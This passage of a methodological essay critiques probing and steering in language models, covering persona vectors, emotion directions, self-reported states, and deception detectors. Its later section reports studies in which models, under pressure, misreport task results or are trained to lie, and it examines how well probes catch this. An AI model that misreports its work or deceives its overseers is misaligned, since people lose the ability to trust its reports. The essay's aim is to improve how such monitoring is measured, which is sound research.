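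If Mallory is right, the tree distances that Hewitt and Manning found in ELMo, a recurrent network, are not structural representations, even though their probe ranked these distances almost as well from ELMo as from BERT. Mallory's view may be too strict, because ELMo's layers multiply numbers computed from the current word by numbers computed from a summary of its neighbours, and so could make some comparisons indirectly. The ELMo result still illustrates how a score can preserve relations that the network has no obvious way to use.

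A network with attention may also ignore relations between hidden states that a probe measures. Suppose a structural probe measures ordinary squared distance, while Q and K keep only the first entry of each hidden state. The probe then puts the states (1, 0) and (1, 5) 25 apart, but both produce the same attention scores. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* tested transformers trained on balanced brackets, where the correct hierarchy is known. Probes could recover each bracket's nesting depth, the distance between brackets and which open bracket had to close next. However, interventions on hidden states and attention patterns showed that the three differed in their causal roles.

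### Information that a network does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They chose training data in which a property such as verb tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property well above chance, and much of the information seemed to come from the networks' pretrained word vectors. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that a task taught a network to encode a property, or that the network needs the property for the task.

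The same year, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced *amnesic probing*, an ablation test. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the method as using a linear probe to erase a property from the hidden states, then measuring the change in the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues also removed random directions for comparison, since removing any direction may lower performance somewhat. In BERT, they found that a property's probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model's word predictions depended on it.

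Other interventions did find that the network used the information. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review, describes an experiment that changed how BERT encoded the boundaries of relative clauses. This affected BERT's subject-verb agreement in ways consistent with the rules of English. Another experiment erased grammatical number at different layers and measured agreement. The review treats such results as preliminary evidence that language models represent syntax. That seems right, because the interventions affected the behaviour that the altered properties should govern.

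### Tracing what produces a probe score

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) compared the computations that produce a direction score with those that produce the next token. They used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with difference-of-means directions for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and "reasoning" (questions that need several steps rather than one fact). They replaced part of each layer with a *transcoder*, which approximates that part's output using a small number of active *features*. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as slurs.

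For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the direction score and which to the model's score for its next token. They then deleted the features found only in the first set, only in the second, or in both. Each cell in the table gives the change in the direction score in Gemma, followed by the share of prompts on which the most likely next token changed.

| Concept | Score before | Delete probe-only features | Delete token-only features | Delete shared features |
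|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | −61.2; 0% | −0.7; 100% | −66.0; 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −40.4; 0% | +0.4; 100% | −27.7; 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | +5.1; 0% | +0.5; 92% | +10.2; 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | −12.0; 25% | 0.0; 100% | −38.9; 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that knowing and saying rely on distinct circuits with largely non-overlapping features, but by their own counts the features seem to overlap more than that. For toxicity, about 190 features contributed only to the probe score and about 166 contributed to both scores, so 47% of the probe's features were shared. Across the four concepts, this share ranged from 46% to 60%. For truthfulness, deleting the shared features removed 93% of the direction score and changed the next token on two-thirds of the prompts.

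The contrast between probe-only and token-only features also follows partly from how the sets were chosen. A feature counts as probe-only if it contributed too little to the next token to be included in the token list, so deleting it should rarely change that token. The results for shared features are more informative, but the experiment doesn't compare deleting them with deleting the same number of random features, so the 67% could reflect either the loss of truth information or general damage from deleting about 190 features.

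The next token is also a narrow test of whether a model uses the information. After a quoted insult, a model may continue the sentence normally and use the information about toxicity only later, when it comments on the quotation. The replication in Llama provides little evidence about truthfulness, because the probe was right only 55.2% of the time and only about 11 features contributed to its score but not to the next-token prediction.

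*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) includes the missing comparison with random features. It decomposes a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features from a *sparse autoencoder*, which, like a transcoder, describes activations by a few active features. It ranks the features by how closely they align with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features that ranked high on both changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones.

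The model used some of what the probe read, but the probe's weights alone were not enough to identify which part. Accounting for how active each feature was identified substantially more of the features that mattered. This fits the earlier distinction between a filter and a pattern, because a probe can put a large weight on a feature that hardly varies in the data.

### When an intervention finds nothing

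To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers often use *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the concept's direction to the hidden states and observing the output. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) steered Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight training checkpoints. Probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at all eight checkpoints, but steering along the probe's direction had practically no effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Xun concludes that as training proceeds, the hidden states encode the variable more and more strongly while the output depends on it less and less.

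Some of this delay is probably real, since the models' own outputs carried little information about the answer early in training. But the largest model's output eventually reached an AUROC of 0.909, so by then the model was using information about the answer. The only clear positive effect of steering came much earlier, at step 8,000. This suggests that the model used the information in a form that steering along the probe's direction didn't change.

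The earlier two-channel example shows how a perfect probe can fail in this way. The hidden state is h = (T + N, N), where the target attribute T is the signal and the nuisance attribute N is the noise. The probe w = (1, −1) recovers T exactly. When T itself increases by 1, h changes by (1, 0), but steering along w changes h by (1, −1). The table shows the results for three networks that read different quantities from h.

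| What the network reads | Does it depend on T? | Effect of a real increase in T | Effect of steering along w |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ = T + N | yes | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ + h₂ = T + 2N | yes | 1 | 0 |
| h₂ = N | no | 0 | −1 |

Steering correctly identifies whether the first network uses T, but it fails to detect that the second does and wrongly suggests that the third does. Ablation along w also fails to detect that the second network uses T, because it never changes h₁ + h₂.

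To tell a bad direction from unused information, it helps to study a case where the network is known to use the attribute. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) does this with birth years in Llama-2-7B, for which Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui had already found directions that change the model's answers. The prompts end in "was born in 19", so the probabilities of the next digit give an expected decade:

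E[d] = Σ d × P(d)

If the model gives the digits 4 and 5 a probability of one half each, the expected decade is 4.5. If a probe has found a direction the model uses, intervening along that direction should raise or lower this number. The paper reports that probes trained without a penalty on large weights favour features that fail this kind of test.

The same problem may explain a result in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026). A linear probe on the language model Minerva-7B distinguished true from false premises with an accuracy of 0.77, but ablation based on the probe changed the output in only three cases, no more than a control with unrelated tokens did. A readout based on how later layers transform the hidden state worked better for both detection and intervention. The failure therefore seems to be at least partly due to the probe's direction.

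*Representation Without Control* (2026) also found that a linear readout worked but steering failed, in a Gemma model. The attribute was whether a gain or loss had been realized or existed only on paper, which affects how much risk people take afterwards. The paper leaves open whether the failure is specific to this attribute, to tasks with numeric answers or to Gemma.

### When an intervention changes something else

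A positive result can also mislead, as the third network in the table shows. Suppose a model's direction for "valid argument" has a cosine of 0.6 with its direction for "believable conclusion". Adding one unit along the first moves the hidden state 0.6 units along the second. If the model now accepts an invalid argument, it may be because of the shift along the believability direction, without the model using its information about validity.

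Interventions can also push hidden states outside their usual range, where the network's response may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Deleting the probe-only features for sentiment in Llama moved a score from −0.47 to +2.40, about five times as far from zero, when it should have brought the score closer to zero. Palit and colleagues describe this as a reduction in magnitude, but it looks more like a reversal.

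In 2025, Marc Canby and colleagues proposed a way to grade interventions in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* An intervention's *completeness* is how thoroughly it changes the target attribute in the hidden states, and its *selectivity* is how little it changes other attributes. They combine the two as

2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

and call the result reliability, though it has nothing to do with repeated measurements. An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 scores 0.45. Every method they tested traded one quality against the other, and nonlinear interventions almost always scored higher than linear ones. More complete and more reliable methods also had larger effects on the models' behaviour, so a weak effect may reflect a weak intervention. One limitation is that they estimate both qualities with further probes,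 so the check depends on the kind of instrument whose results it is supposed to clarify.

Researchers can also set a check that an intervention must pass before they interpret its results. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) steered hidden states during step-by-step reasoning to test whether a decoded answer controlled the final one. The intervention failed a check set beforehand, so the paper drew no conclusion about whether the decoded answer had a causal role. This is more careful than treating the failure as evidence that the model ignored the information.

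Strong control over behaviour doesn't show that a direction represents the concept it is named after. *Behavior Is Not Representation* compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with sparse-autoencoder features for the same concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were almost orthogonal to those features. The autoencoder may have missed or split some concepts, so this result doesn't prove that the vectors fail to represent them. But a vector can change the output by triggering a later computation that has little to do with the concept.

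A probe can also miss information that the network uses. *Steerable but Not Decodable* studied *function vectors*, which make a model perform a particular task when added to its hidden states. In ten cases where steering worked but a simple readout failed, a small neural network used as a probe recovered the information in five. None of the decoders the researchers tried worked in the other five. *Language Models as Models of Language* treats probing as an upper bound on the information a model could use, but a failed linear probe provides no such bound because the model may read the information in another way.

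A more natural intervention takes its replacement hidden state from a real input. For the sarcastic review, a researcher could rewrite the text as sincere criticism, run the network on it, and copy the hidden state into the run on the original. If the guessed rating falls, the network uses something that differs between the two versions. The copied state is one the network can produce, although it may not fit with the rest of the original run. It also carries over every difference between the texts, so the rewrite has to change as little besides the sarcasm as possible, like the edits Klein used to separate service from food.

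## Which claims about learned concepts depend on which conditions?

Like evidence of use, each of the other conditions matters to only some claims. The table sorts seven common claims about an attribute X by the weakest scale type that would support each one.

| Claim | Weakest sufficient scale type | Further conditions | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is decodable at this layer" | nominal | a stated dataset and kind of probe; a baseline, if the claim credits the network's training | the probe does no better than guessing on new inputs, or than a probe on an untrained network |
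| "This input has more X than that one" | ordinal | selectivity; the same zero point for both kinds of input | the scores often reverse an independent order |
| "X doubled" | ratio | a zero that means "no X" | an equally good rescaling gives another ratio |
| "Network A represents X more than network B" | ordinal | the same data for both; reliability across prompts; use | new prompts reverse the order, or A turns out not to use X |
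| "Concepts X and Y are similar" | ordinal, compared with other pairs | coordinates or an inner product that the network fixes | a change of coordinates that keeps every output reverses the order of pairs |
| "The network believes p" | nominal, or probabilities for degrees of belief | the four standards for belief | the score follows an assigned role, or behaviour doesn't depend on it |
| "Flag inputs above this threshold" | ordinal | few enough errors at that threshold on the inputs to come | misses or false alarms exceed the limit on new inputs |

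"X doubled" is the hardest of these claims to support. *PERSONA* (2026) comes close to testing it by steering a model with different multiples of a trait's direction and then giving the model a personality questionnaire. The scores rose almost linearly with the multiple, except for "dependable", which levelled off. But even with a linear rise, doubling the multiple need not double the score. If the score is 3 + 0.5α, where α is the multiple, doubling α from 1 to 2 raises the score only from 3.5 to 4. The change from the unsteered score does double, but it is measured in questionnaire points, and equal differences in points may not represent equal differences in the trait.

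### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *persona vectors*, difference-of-means directions for character traits such as sycophancy. One mean is taken over a model's answers under prompts that call for the trait, and the other over its answers under prompts that call for its absence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors as a tool for controlling and monitoring traits. Monitoring a single trait only requires that the scores rank conversations correctly by how strongly they show it, as long as the conversations share a zero point.

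Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used persona vectors for a more demanding purpose. They computed vectors for eight pairs of opposite traits in a small Llama model, using 400 of its responses. Another language model rated how strongly each response showed the trait, from 0 to 100, and they kept only the responses rated on the intended side of 50. A new chatbot's *persona score* is the projection onto the vector of a single hidden state, taken at the last token of the chatbot's instructions. They applied a normalisation meant to make the scores comparable across traits, then showed users all the scores in one circular chart.

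In a study with online participants, people misjudged the "trait activations" for 11 of 15 traits. This conclusion assumes that the persona scores are correct, and therefore that a person's estimate and a projection are on the same scale. Normalising them can't establish that, just as putting heights and weights on a common range doesn't make them measures of the same thing. The mismatch could mean that people predict chatbots' behaviour badly or that the persona scores do. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing both the estimates and the scores with how the chatbots went on to behave.

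Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested whether a persona vector works like a slider. They steered two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, towards 53 traits at strengths from 0 to 2.5, and a language model rated the responses from 0 to 100. In Qwen, at the highest strength, 19 general traits such as sarcasm and optimism rose by an average of 21.4 points, while nine traits of a good assistant, such as resourcefulness, rose by only 3.8. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mostly affects traits that depart from a model's defaults and hardly affects the defaults themselves.

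That may be true, but the ratings can't establish it. Zeng and colleagues call a trait "natural" if its unsteered rating is at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points, so by definition steering barely raises the ratings of natural traits. A trait rated 90 also has only 10 points left to gain, so the model might have become much more resourceful than the rating could show. Steering in the negative direction would avoid this ceiling.

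Their pairwise experiment is stronger evidence against the slider. When they steered Qwen with two vectors at once, both traits in some pairs fell more than 20 points below the levels they had each reached alone. The effect of one vector therefore depends on which others are present. But some pairs combine well. *PERSONA* reported that steering with "outgoing" and "compassionate" together raised both traits.

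### Emotion directions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about characters who feel that emotion. The researchers averaged the hidden states over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions in which hidden states vary on neutral text, to reduce the influence of nuisance attributes.

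They then made several claims, which need different conditions. One is that the scores respond to a prompt's meaning and not just its words. To test this, they changed a single number in a prompt and found that the "terrified" score in the later layers is higher when a user reports having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol instead of 1,000 mg. Because the prompts are otherwise identical, this is good evidence about which one ranks higher in fear, but it would not support a claim about how *much* more fearful it is.

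Another claim, that these directions influence the model's preferences, requires that the model use them. The model chose one activity from each of the 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities' scores along the "blissful" direction correlated with their Elo scores at 0.71, and their scores along the "hostile" direction at −0.74. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's Elo score by an average of 212, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. The researchers used unsteered activities as the control.

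The intervention supports the claim about use, at least for the direction of the effects, but their sizes are harder to interpret. The steering vector was large, at half the length of a typical hidden state. The researchers also describe the effects of 35 emotions as proportional to the original correlations because the two had a correlation of 0.85, but proportionality would also require the line relating them to pass through zero. Finally, each choice records only which activity won. If the choices were perfectly consistent, they would determine the order of the activities but not the gaps between their Elo scores.

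The third claim is about similarity. Directions for fear and anxiety have a high cosine, and those for joy and sadness have a negative one. Subtracting the overall average makes the 171 vectors add up to zero, so some cosines must be negative. Which pairs are negative is still informative, and so is the agreement with people's ratings. Across 45 emotions, the main axis of variation had a correlation of 0.81 with how pleasant people find each emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues treat these findings as a sanity check and say that a simple text encoder might give similar ones.

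The directions track whichever emotion matters at a given point in the text, which may be the user's or a story character's. To look for a speaker's lasting emotional state, the researchers trained a separate classifier on dialogues in which speakers hid their emotion or talked about something else. On new dialogues, it picked the right one of 15 emotions between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, against 7% by chance. This accuracy supports only the claim that the emotion can be decoded in these dialogues. The researchers did not claim to have found a lasting emotional state, because the ordinary documents that the classifier scored highest had little discernible emotional content.

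### Asking the model for a number

It takes less work to ask a model about its own state. Developers have, for example, asked models to rate their own sentiment when assessing the models' welfare. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared such ratings with probe scores in eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. At every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, then deleted the question before the conversation continued. Each probe was the difference between two class means, with each entry divided by its within-class variance.

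Two tests of the probes did not use the ratings. In the first, steering along a probe's direction changed the model's replies in a way that another model could recognise with a median accuracy of 82%. In the second, replies scored higher when the model was told to express the high end of a concept than when it was told to do the opposite, in all 32 combinations of model and concept. This is decent evidence that the scores reflect the emotion *expressed* in a reply, which may differ from an internal state.

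The ratings hardly followed these scores. Over ten turns, average ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the matching probe scores fell. A difference of one standard deviation in the probe score before the question was associated with a difference of only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the concept. For the probe score just before the model answered, the range was 0.09 to 0.33. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking the question changes the state being rated, since it moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations.

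A question about the *length* of the previous reply moved the scores just as far, which suggests another explanation for that shift. It seems more likely that any request for a number changes the hidden states along these directions than that both questions change how happy the model is. In that case, the probe's zero point differs between ordinary replies and ratings, which is a failure of measurement invariance. The stronger association after the question is also hard to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to give.

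The study's design closely resembles Campbell and Fiske's, with four attributes and two methods. By their standard, two measures of the same attribute should agree better than two measures of different attributes that share a method. Instead, ratings of different concepts correlated with one another at 0.23 on average, well above any association between a rating and its own probe before the question. After the question, a rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in 9 of the 32 combinations, while choosing among the four probes at random would give 8.

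Steering along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the models use something along these directions when they answer. But this doesn't show that each rating is specific to its own concept. A model's ratings of itself were also associated with its ratings of the user almost as strongly as with its ratings of "the assistant". These ratings therefore can't support even the claim that "the model is happier now than before", which needs only an ordinal scale. In larger models, ratings of different concepts were less alike, and models' ratings of themselves differed more from their ratings of the user. But the association between a rating and the probe score before the question did not get stronger with size, and ratings did not become more specific to their own probes. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, and every model answered without reasoning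 first.

### Detectors need a good threshold

A deception probe could score a small fib above an elaborate fraud and still be an excellent detector, provided that both score above the threshold and honest answers score below it. Applying the same strictly increasing function to the scores and the threshold would not change which answers it flags.

A high AUROC is not enough, however. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had language models carry out everyday tasks with simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, under pressure to misreport the result. Another model compared each final report with the record of what had happened. The researchers then trained a probe to detect false claims, and it had an AUROC of 0.979 on real runs by Gemini models. The table shows how many of the 37 runs with false claims the probe caught at three thresholds.

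| False alarms per neutral turn | Runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

The AUROC equals the detection rate averaged over all possible false-alarm rates, most of which are far too high for practical use. The false-alarm rates here are also per turn, while the detection rates are per run. The benchmark's runs lasted 16 turns on average. If false alarms were independent, an honest run of that length would trigger at least one about 15% of the time at the strictest threshold.

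Zhang and colleagues also replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's hidden states. The score therefore describes how GLM processes a report that Gemini wrote, and it can't measure what Gemini believed or intended. A detector doesn't need to measure either, and the labels were about whether reports were misleading, not about intent.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known deception probe in 2025. They trained it on hidden states from a model told either to be honest or to deceive, and averaged its output over the tokens of a response. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney repeated the work and found a discrepancy in how the published code set the threshold. The code used the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled over all the ordinary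 responses, but the threshold should have come from each response's average score because the detector judges whole responses. With that correction, the detection rate on role-playing prompts fell from 96% to 73.2%.

The two thresholds can differ. Suppose 98 ordinary responses have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two others have 5 tokens each, all scoring 3. Only 10 of the 19,610 tokens score above 0, so the 99th percentile for tokens is 0. But 2% of the responses average 3, so a threshold just above 0 gives twice the intended 1% rate of false alarms.

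Even the corrected figure is less reassuring where deception is rare. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, 100,000 responses would produce about 73 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 7% of the alarms would be correct. That might be acceptable if a second check were easy to run.

Cooney also tested the method on the models trained to lie, described earlier, with a new probe for each model. The median AUROC was 0.75, down from 0.91 on prompted lies, and the median balanced accuracy was 0.52, down from 0.85 and barely above chance. The probes still tended to score lies above honest answers, but the threshold barely separated the two. If the scores for lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of 0.68 at the best threshold and 0.54 at a threshold with 1% false alarms. The weaker ranking may therefore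 be enough to explain the low balanced accuracy at such a strict threshold, even if the threshold did not drift.

### Is prediction enough?

One could reply to much of this that preventing harm doesn't require a theory of measurement. Cooney distinguishes two hopes for lie detectors. The *weak hope*, which Cooney considers plausible, is that they will be useful alongside other tools, even if they detect something that only correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour. The *strong hope*, which Cooney considers far out of reach, is that they will support confident claims about beliefs, for example that a model is at least 95% likely not to believe it has some goal. Cooney also notes that a model may have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it honestly, so auditors have to look for harmful goals directly anyway.

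The weak hope seems a sound basis for using detectors, because it requires only a useful ranking and a threshold that works, and one can test both on labelled examples. One can defend control in the same way. If adding a vector reliably makes a model less sycophantic, it doesn't matter whether the vector's scores form an interval scale. But someone still has to measure how sycophantic the responses are, so steering moves the measurement problem from the hidden states to the rater, as the ceiling in Zeng and colleagues' ratings shows.

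The pragmatic reply also doesn't cover some current uses of probes, such as testing whether a new version of a model is more deceptive than the old one. An auditor who compares the average probe scores assumes that equal differences in score are equal differences in deception, and that the zero point did not move when the hidden states changed. Comparing the share of responses flagged avoids the first assumption but still requires the same error rates in both versions. The only safe way to check that the error rates match is to label some responses from each version.

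Comparisons of detectors can avoid these assumptions. Cooney found that detectors for prompted lies worked better in more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 across 31 models. These correlations are based on rates of correct classification, so it doesn't matter that each model had its own probe with its own unit, but they don't measure which model lies more.

Prediction also depends on a condition from measurement theory, a limited form of measurement invariance. A threshold chosen on ordinary chat works elsewhere only if honest answers exceed it about equally often there, though this need not hold at other points on the scale. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* notes that the eight published probes it tested are all linear and differ mainly in their training data, so there is little reason to expect their thresholds to work far from those data.

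### What should papers report?

*Case Study*, an online assessment of probing classifiers, proposes a checklist that draws on several sciences. Its measurement criteria are reliability, invariance, separation from a baseline, sensitivity, calibration and coverage of the construct. The checklist also includes agreement with other methods, low scores on related concepts, and interventions. *Case Study* grades a claim as "proposed" if a successful probe is the only evidence for it. An intervention along the probe's direction can raise the grade to "causally suggestive", and adding control tasks and agreement between methods can raise it to "mechanistically supported".

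The most useful item in *Case Study* is probably the simplest, which is to check whether a paper reports that "the model represents X" when its evidence shows only that X can be linearly decoded from a certain layer on a certain dataset. Reporting only the narrower result takes no extra work and would correct many overstatements.

Other parts of the checklist are less convincing. It describes a probe's failure as informative, but also notes that linear probes can miss nonlinear representations, as they did for black and white discs in Othello. It treats a measurement without an intervention as lacking internal validity, which is right for claims about what a network uses but not for a probe used only to classify texts. None of its six measurement criteria covers what arithmetic the scores support, so a paper could satisfy all six and still average ordinal scores or report that a trait doubled.

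Giving all probing results a single grade also mixes claims that need different evidence. A paper would do better to state its claim in a form like those in the table and report the matching test. For a detector, it would report the detection rate at the intended false-alarm rate, with both counted per response or both per run. It would also report which data were used to set the threshold, and the false-alarm rate on new kinds of input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that small changes, such as the choice of layer, can greatly alter the detection rate, so the paper should also report the range of detection rates across such choices.

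A ranking of inputs should be tested by checking that it agrees with an independent order and stays the same under edits that change only a nuisance attribute. A ranking of networks should be tested by repeating it with other prompts, and Noël's study of evaluation awareness suggests this can require dozens of versions. Wilam's rule that each score should come with a stated population of inputs would help with all of these claims. Zeng and colleagues set a good example for classifications by moving their cut-offs to see which labels changed and advising readers to treat the three categories as coarse groups, not precise verdicts on single traits.
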